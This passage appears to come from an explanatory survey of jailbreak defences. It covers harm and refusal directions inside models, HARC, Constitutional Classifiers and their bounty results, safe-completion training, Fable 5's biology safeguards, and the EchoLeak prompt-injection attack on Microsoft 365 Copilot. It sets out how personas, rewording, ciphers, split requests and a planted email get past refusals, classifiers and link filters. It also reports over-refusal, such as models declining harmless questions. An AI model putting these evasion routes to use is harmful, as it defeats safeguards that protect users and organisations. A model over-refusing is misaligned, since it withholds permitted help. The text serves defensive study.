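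The obvious response is to analyse the whole conversation. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an analyser that does this and takes several votes on whether the user's intent is malicious. If the vote is close, it reconsiders the conversation along with the competing explanations. But a longer history gives an analyser more harmless material to misread. A crime writer might ask about poisons, alibis and police procedure in one afternoon, and those questions look more suspicious together than separately.

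## HARC: recognising harm and refusing are separate inside the model

A defence that recovers the hidden request still relies on the model to refuse it, and a model can recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway. In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a Microsoft study from July, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured separate internal signals for harm and refusal and found that different attacks suppress different signals. They then trained models so that both signals would rise on harmful requests.

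### Directions in a model's activations

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model updates. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and a direction is a line along which that point can move. Some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its sentiment.

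Researchers often find a direction with a difference of means. They run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives *v* a length of 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so *v* is (1, 0), and a prompt's score along it is the value of its first activation.

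The method picks up any difference between the two sets. This is a problem for studying harm, because a well-trained model refuses most plain harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing it from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. We can't tell from this answer whether the direction made yoga seem harmful or made the model refuse and then supply a reason.

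### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated recognising harm from refusing by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers that the software adds after the request.

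At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests that it answered resembled those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those of harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. The representation at the end of the request therefore seems to track harm, while the one at the end of the prompt seems to track whether the model will refuse. On Llama 2, the directions at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

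In the longer write-up of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues consider the objection that the second position might also track harm, and that the model misjudges these requests by the time it gets there. To test this, they asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Adding the harm direction to a request about baking a cake changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changed it from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, the answer about the bomb should have stayed "Certainly". The refusal direction seems instead to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever the question.

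### Personas, rewording and code

Chua and colleagues used these two directions to study successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They chose DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. They also derived a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers, to see what happened once it began writing. On Llama, the results at a late layer were:

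| Prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| DAN | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Lower than for harmless prompts | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Moderate |

DAN fits the idea that a persona can stop a refusal without hiding the harm. CodeAttack seems to hide the harm, which leaves little to trigger a refusal.

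PAIR's success is harder to explain. If adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse to discuss yoga, a prompt that already activates that direction should fail. Chua and colleagues also report PAIR's harm scores on Qwen inconsistently, as moderate to high in one place and negative in another, so the PAIR pattern is best treated as a finding about Llama.

One possible explanation is that refusal depends on more than one direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Changing the activations had less effect on refusal when the written reasoning stayed fixed, so the reasoning helped determine whether the model refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each category of request.

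Because the harm signal returns during the answer, Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. But they built the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful text should score high on it almost by construction. They also plotted each attack at the token where its signals peaked, which makes a recovery more likely to appear. The result shows that harm can be read from the activations at that point, which is enough for a defence to use, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

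### Training both signals to rise

HARC fine-tunes a model with a small set of added weights, equal to about 1% of the original model's on Llama 8B. For each prompt, let *p*ₕ be the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the request and the harm direction. Let *p*ᵣ be the similarity between the activations at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The loss on a harmful prompt is

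L = max(0, m − pₕ) + max(0, m − pᵣ)

where *m* is a target of 0.5. Training lowers the loss by pushing up any signal that is below the target. If a prompt had a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, and all the pressure would fall on refusal. On a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, *p*ₕ) + max(0, *p*ᵣ), which pushes both signals down to zero.

Chua and colleagues apply the same formulas to the answer, using the second pair of directions and activations averaged over the first 32 tokens. The full loss is

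L_total = L_prompt + L_answer + 10 L_KL + L_refusal

L_KL penalises the model for changing its word predictions on harmless prompts. It has the largest weight because fine-tuning can easily damage ordinary abilities. L_refusal trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The directions shift as the model changes, so the system recalculates them every 200 steps and blends them with the old ones.

Despite the name, the formula doesn't make either signal depend on the other. It raises each signal separately on harmful training prompts, so whether they also rise together on a jailbreak has to be tested. They did in Llama on DAN and PAIR prompts, which moved close to plain harmful requests after training, with high harm and refusal signals before the answer.

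CodeAttack stayed close to harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that the loss can strengthen a signal only where some of it already exists, because the training pressure grows with the strength of the signal. That is not how a cosine behaves. If θ is the angle between activations *h* and a direction, the pressure on *h* has size

sin θ / ‖h‖

which is greatest when the two are perpendicular and the signal is zero. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained few prompts like CodeAttack's, so the model never learned to raise its signals on them. If so, adding disguised code to the training data should help.

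### Attack success and over-refusal

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on PAIR, CodeAttack, DeepInception and PAP, which rewrites requests to be more persuasive. They report that average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Their "attack success rate" measures the average harmfulness of the answers, not the share of attempts that succeeded. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.1 could mean that a tenth of the answers were fully harmful or that many were slightly harmful.

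They compared HARC with five other methods:

- **Fine-tuning on refusals** uses the same training data as HARC but only teaches the model to produce the example answers.
- **DPO** trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- **Circuit Breakers** changes the model's internal activity on harmful requests so that it no longer resembles the original model's.
- **RepBend** also reshapes internal activity during training.
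- **CAST** adds a refusal direction while the model is running, when a condition is met.

The table shows the average harm score across the four attacks, and the share of safe XSTest questions that each model refused.

| Method | Llama 8B: harm score | Llama 8B: safe questions refused | Qwen 7B: harm score | Qwen 7B: safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
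| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 5.7% |

HARC does not have the lowest harm score on either model, but the methods that score lower when used alone refuse far more safe questions. RepBend refused every safe question on Qwen, so its low harm score means little. HARC also barely changed average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

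The average combines very different results for different attacks. On Llama, HARC reduced the score for PAIR from 0.47 to 0.06, but for CodeAttack only from 0.35 to 0.29. Fine-tuning on refusals instead raised the CodeAttack score to 0.455. Chua and colleagues report no score for DAN, so the only evidence that HARC stops DAN comes from the internal signals.

They also tested which parts of the loss mattered, using a harm score averaged over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack:

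| Training | Llama 8B: harm score | Llama 8B: safe questions refused | Qwen 7B: harm score | Qwen 7B: safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_refusal and L_KL only | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| With the prompt term | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| With the answer term | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| With both terms | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

The terms for the internal signals clearly help compared with the first row, which uses ordinary refusal training without them. Using both terms causes less over-refusal than using the best single one, but it stops attacks no better. This weakens the argument that a defence needs the answer term to catch attacks that hide harm in the prompt. On Llama, the answer term alone did best against CodeAttack, as that argument predicts, but on Qwen the prompt term alone did best.

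Over-refusal looks worse on larger models. HARC cut the average harm score from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen 2.5 72B. But refusals on CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, rose from 2.0% to 7.4% on Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues call this close to the original rate, which understates the more than fivefold increase on Qwen. They do not report results for harmless requests inside personas or stories, so the effect on novelists is unknown.

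The HARC paper also did not test attackers who know how HARC works. Someone with access to the model's weights can undo HARC by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, compared with about 400 for Circuit Breakers.

### Do jailbreaks make harmful requests look safe?

The earlier paper *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that DAN leaves the harm signal intact. It concluded that jailbreaks work by making harmful requests look safe to the model. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish plain harmful prompts from harmless versions of them. They then applied the probes to seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models.

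In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. On Llama 2 7B, DeepInception and two attacks that rewrite the request as code or another task looked safe in every layer. PAIR and AutoDAN looked harmful again in the final layers.

These probes probably measured refusal as much as harm. They read only the last token of the prompt, which is where Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents refusal. When He and colleagues converted the probes' directions into words, two of the three types gave "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" at the other. These words fit willingness to answer at least as well as they fit a concept of safety, which is what He and colleagues took them to show.

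On that reading, the two studies mostly agree. He and colleagues' probes classified PAIR prompts as harmful at the last token, and Chua and colleagues found an active refusal signal there. Attacks that used code looked safe in both studies. The studies disagree mainly about what to call the signal, although a proper test would measure both positions on the same prompts and models.

A finding in *JailbreakLens* may also help explain how PAIR can succeed while the refusal signal is active. Some jailbroken answers start with a refusal and then provide the harmful content anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal signal was strong for the first few words and then faded.

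In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed. All the underlying requests were harmful, so a probe could not separate successes from failures just by recognising harm. The probes were at least 70% accurate on attack methods seen in training, and over 80% on three of the five models. On methods left out of training, they often did worse than random guessing.

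This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that attacks affect the signals in different ways. When Kirch and colleagues used their probes to change the models' behaviour, nonlinear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, which suggests that two linear directions give an incomplete description.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found more in common between attacks, since a direction taken from one class of jailbreak could make other, dissimilar classes less effective. This is compatible with the poor transfer of Kirch and colleagues' probes if attacks start in different ways but eventually affect some of the same internal processes. A probe trained on how one attack starts would then miss the others, even though changing the shared processes could stop several.

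A more recent paper, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), supports the separation between recognising harm and refusing. It compares 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes could already distinguish harmful prompts before that training, and on average the training did not make them easier to distinguish. But in all 18 models, it strengthened the parts that push towards refusal. Weng and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken both harm recognition and refusal, while others mainly weaken refusal.

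### How the signals relate to mechanism and payload

The harm and refusal signals measure how the model responds to the whole prompt, so they do not correspond to the payload and the attack mechanism, which are parts of what the attacker writes. For example, a plain harmful request has no attack mechanism but activates both signals. FrameShield's goal and framing representations are closer to the two parts of a prompt.

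The link is that the payload usually raises the harm signal, which usually leads to refusal, and a mechanism can interfere at either step. The best evidence comes from the role-play wrappers in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. Chowdhury, Chang and Li first measured the average difference *r* between the activations for harmful and harmless requests without a wrapper. They then measured the same difference *d* inside the wrapper and calculated

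retention = (d · r) / ‖r‖²

A value near 1 means the wrapper leaves the difference intact, and a value near 0 means little of it remains in the original direction. When a wrapper overcame a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened just before the answer. Reversing selected changes at that second point restored refusal, so those changes helped cause the jailbreak.

These wrappers, like DAN, keep the payload's original wording. PAIR and CodeAttack rewrite it, and on Llama both suppressed the harm signal. A reasonable hypothesis is that a mechanism that only surrounds the payload mainly interferes with refusal, while one that rewords it can also hide the harm.

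A detector based on the harm signal would then be a kind of payload check, strong against personas and weak against disguise. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, and its results only partly fit this prediction. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, even though persuasion often involves rewording the request. The type of rewording may therefore matter. When a disguise does hide the harm, a defender can wait until the model starts to answer. Some of the harm signal returns at that point, and output filters have text to judge.

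## Constitutional Classifiers: blocking by subject and by output

A jailbreak that overcomes a model's refusal still has to produce the forbidden content, so a separate classifier can look for that content in the request and the answer. Anthropic built such classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. An amateur attempting a complex scientific process needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a prompt that works on only one question is of limited use. A universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards.

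### Turning written rules into training data

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of subjects that the classifiers should block and subjects that they should allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic turns the list into training data in three steps:

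1. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes requests on all the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software varies the requests and answers by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, without changing their meaning.

The third step trains the classifier on attack mechanisms so that it learns to ignore them. If a forbidden request keeps its "harmful" label when it is translated into French, paraphrased or placed inside a persona, and allowed requests go through the same changes, the mechanism no longer predicts the label and the classifier has to rely on the payload. Adding more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers. FrameShield, by contrast, tries to recognise the framing whatever the goal.

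Including training data generated from the allowed subjects also improved robustness by more than 40%. Without these examples, a classifier is worse at telling harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry. The operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets more attacks through.

### Checking the prompt and the answer

The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model stops writing.

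A stopped answer stays stopped, so what matters is the highest score so far. By the end of training, the output classifier's prediction after token *t* is

p(t) = maximum of σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ)

where *z* is the raw score at each token and σ converts it to a probability. One high score in a harmless answer therefore counts as a mistake, even if every later score is low. Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues start with the separate scores and gradually shift to the maximum.

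Stopping an answer partway can be too late if the harmful part has already appeared. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system blocked 96.7% of attempts, but in 1.17% of attempts the user would have received harmful information before the answer stopped.

An attacker can also try to make the model write its answer in a code that the output classifier can't read. To prevent this, the input classifier blocks any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a private language, even if the hidden message is harmless. This rule targets the attack mechanism, so it could also block someone inventing a cipher for a treasure hunt.

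### A bounty programme and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400).

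None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The most successful participants mostly changed the payload. They reworded questions to sound innocent, or produced very long answers that happened to match enough points on the marking scheme. No successful attack used a well-known universal jailbreak that leaves the harmful request explicit, as one would expect from a defence that judges both the request and the answer.

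Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different levels of protection:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model has a low rate, probably because many participants changed their questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden information. The comparison between rows is more useful than any single rate. Safety training did little against these prompts, while the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

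However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for deployment. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with automatically generated attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

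In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system guarded in this way answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The successful methods included encodings, role-play, prompt injection and replacing revealing words with harmless ones.

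The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, motivated people found a universal jailbreak within days.

A defence can reduce harm even if some answers get through, because errors build up over a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an amateur completes each step with probability 95% when given a full answer and 50% when given a half-detailed one. If the classifiers leave a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a partial one, the chance of completing a step is

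0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would do better because they can notice mistakes and ask again. The calculation also doesn't apply to a harm that needs only one good answer.

### The 2026 successor

The first system judged the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. One scatters a harmful request through harmless text and has the model reassemble it. The other has the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Both can make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

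Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It takes more compute to run, so they developed versions that need less. In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a harm score from the protected model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no compute. It uses the kind of harm signal that HARC found while a model was writing its answer.

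The probe has to judge unfinished answers, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where *z* is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all the scored positions *s*, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Harmless openings get low scores and so have little influence on training. A confident false alarm gets a high weight and a large penalty.

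Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost compared with first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
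| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, the last would still show a rate this low about 15% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty participants didn't find one for the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

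Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at about 1% and describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older design in the table above, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The final system's refusal rate was slightly higher than those of the two versions before it.

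### When two checks miss the same attacks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and the operator blocks whatever either one flags. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But attacks that fool one check often fool another. If each check misses a fraction *m* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

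With *m* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Once the first check has missed an attack, the second misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the second check adds nothing and 10% of attacks get through.

This is why a weaker but different check can be more useful than another copy of a good one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers.

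Using both checks gives more protection but also wrongly blocks more users. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the pair flags about 2% when their errors are independent and 1.5% when their errors correlate at 0.5.

In a cascade, by contrast, the second stage only receives what the first one flags. If each stage independently misses 10% of attacks and both must flag an attack to block it, the cascade catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive. In Anthropic's final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly a hundred times as much as the system blocks.

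Meta's two classifiers should make different errors, because Llama Guard screens for harmful content and Prompt Guard screens for attack patterns. A plain harmful request contains no attack pattern, so the pair does no better on it than Llama Guard alone. An elaborate persona may make the payload harder for Llama Guard to detect but the attack easier for Prompt Guard to detect. Their errors could then be negatively correlated, and fewer than 1% of attacks might get past both.

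Softly worded requests with no obvious attack pattern are harder to catch, because Llama Guard often misses them and they contain little that Prompt Guard would flag. Attackers who know about both checks will look for such prompts, so a correlation measured on old attacks may underestimate how often both checks miss the same prompt.

### Safe completions

Developers can also train the model itself to focus on its output. Conventional refusal training teaches a model to answer fully if it judges a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They asked OpenAI's o3 model in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. It answered the version that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the more suspicious one, although an answer to either would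 have been equally useful to an attacker.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards each answer according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. The publisher's chatbot, asked who the murderer is, could name the culprit (helpfulness 1, safety 0), refuse flatly (0.1 and 1) or discuss the clues from the early chapters without revealing the ending (0.6 and 1). These invented scores give rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training would favour the third answer. The prompt still matters, however. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that the model would otherwise give.

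Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion and refusal versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%.

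GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

The prompts came from ordinary use, so these results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the training. A safe completion also depends on the judgment of the model under attack. A persona that gets past refusal might also get past this training, but an external classifier can still block the answer.

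### Dual-use knowledge on Claude Fable 5

Some payloads are harmful or useful depending on who receives them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Even when a classifier correctly recognises the subject of such a request, that isn't enough to determine whether it should block the request.

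The 2025 classifiers already flagged some harmless technical questions. The chemical-weapons version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. In the 2026 work, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin": the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but close to the boundary. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. According to Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, Anthropic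 said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial, but blocking more subjects must have affected many more people.

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak had prompted the controls and that a new classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. This figure applies to one known attack and is a poor predictor of how the classifier will handle the next one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier also rejects harmless programming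 tasks more often.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) later reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These are large improvements for users, but these figures don't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

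Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, which makes it unsuitable for professional biology research. Better classifiers can't fully solve this, because a legitimate researcher and an attacker may send identical requests. Anthropic is instead developing access for verified researchers.

### Other subjects and requests in pieces

A classifier trained on one subject offers no protection on others. The chemical-weapons constitution lists forging identity documents and running financial scams among the subjects the classifier should let through, so that it learns to flag only chemical weapons. The model's own safety training has to handle other harmful subjects. This narrowness helps most novelists, because a story about a pickpocket, for example, is far from the blocked subject.

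An attacker can also get around a payload check by splitting a request into pieces. A reader could ask the publisher's chatbot, in separate conversations, which characters survive the book, which have an alibi and which appear in the sequel. Each answer might be acceptable, but together they could identify the murderer. An exchange classifier can connect pieces within one conversation, but it has no access to other conversations.

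Reviewing conversations afterwards may help, since an operator can compare those from the same account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to find conversations worth reviewing, in which Claude assesses after each response whether the conversation involves potential harm. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures leave out attacks that both Claude and the classifier missed. Anthropic has used the method since June, and it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

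A classifier also has to be running to block anything. During the bounty programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which briefly made one report look like a universal jailbreak. In August 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much larger gap, in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

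## EchoLeak: a prompt injection whose payload was an ordinary action

A content classifier has nothing to block when the attacker wants an ordinary action. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's private data by sending an employee one email. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It had Copilot look up information and display its answer, which Copilot routinely does for employees.

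### What one email could reach

Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. When an employee asks a question, it searches the material that employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia (2025) writes in Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, that the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can email them, so an outsider's text can end up in the same prompt as confidential documents.

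Anything in that prompt could leak, including the earlier conversation, the documents Copilot had just fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation.

The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to use Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that this happens at least occasionally. The attack begins when a question leads Copilot to retrieve the email, and Aim's researchers wrote the email so that questions on many workplace subjects would do this.

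| Stage | What the attacker needed | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The email reaches the model | A classifier that looks for injected instructions |
| Retrieval | An employee's question brings up the email | Only the search for relevant material |
| Selection | The model picks out private information | Nothing, because Copilot had permission to read it |
| Exit | The answer contains a web address that includes the information | A filter that removes links to outside sites |
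| Sending | The employee's browser requests that address automatically, as it does for pictures | A browser rule that allows only approved sites |
| Cover | The answer does not mention the email | Copilot's habit of citing its sources |

The email read like ordinary instructions to the employee, so the classifier missed it. The link filter did not recognise every kind of link, and the approved sites included a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to an outside site. Aim's first working version needed the employee to click a link, and another needed the employee to accept an invitation to a website, but the final version needed neither.

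Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for a fix, and attributed it partly to the time needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings on June 11. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

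The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration against a real product. It was also less novel than the publicity suggested. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison's (2025) post about Ravia's article, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks all combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or could extract only limited kinds of data.

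### Why a harmful-content filter sees nothing wrong

Suppose a publisher of detective novels gives its staff an assistant like Copilot. An editor asks it to send a summary of the last chapter to the printer. A gossip site then plants an email that makes the assistant send the same summary to the site. The two actions differ only in who asked for them and who receives the summary. A filter for harmful content passes both, as it is designed to, because a plot summary contains nothing dangerous.

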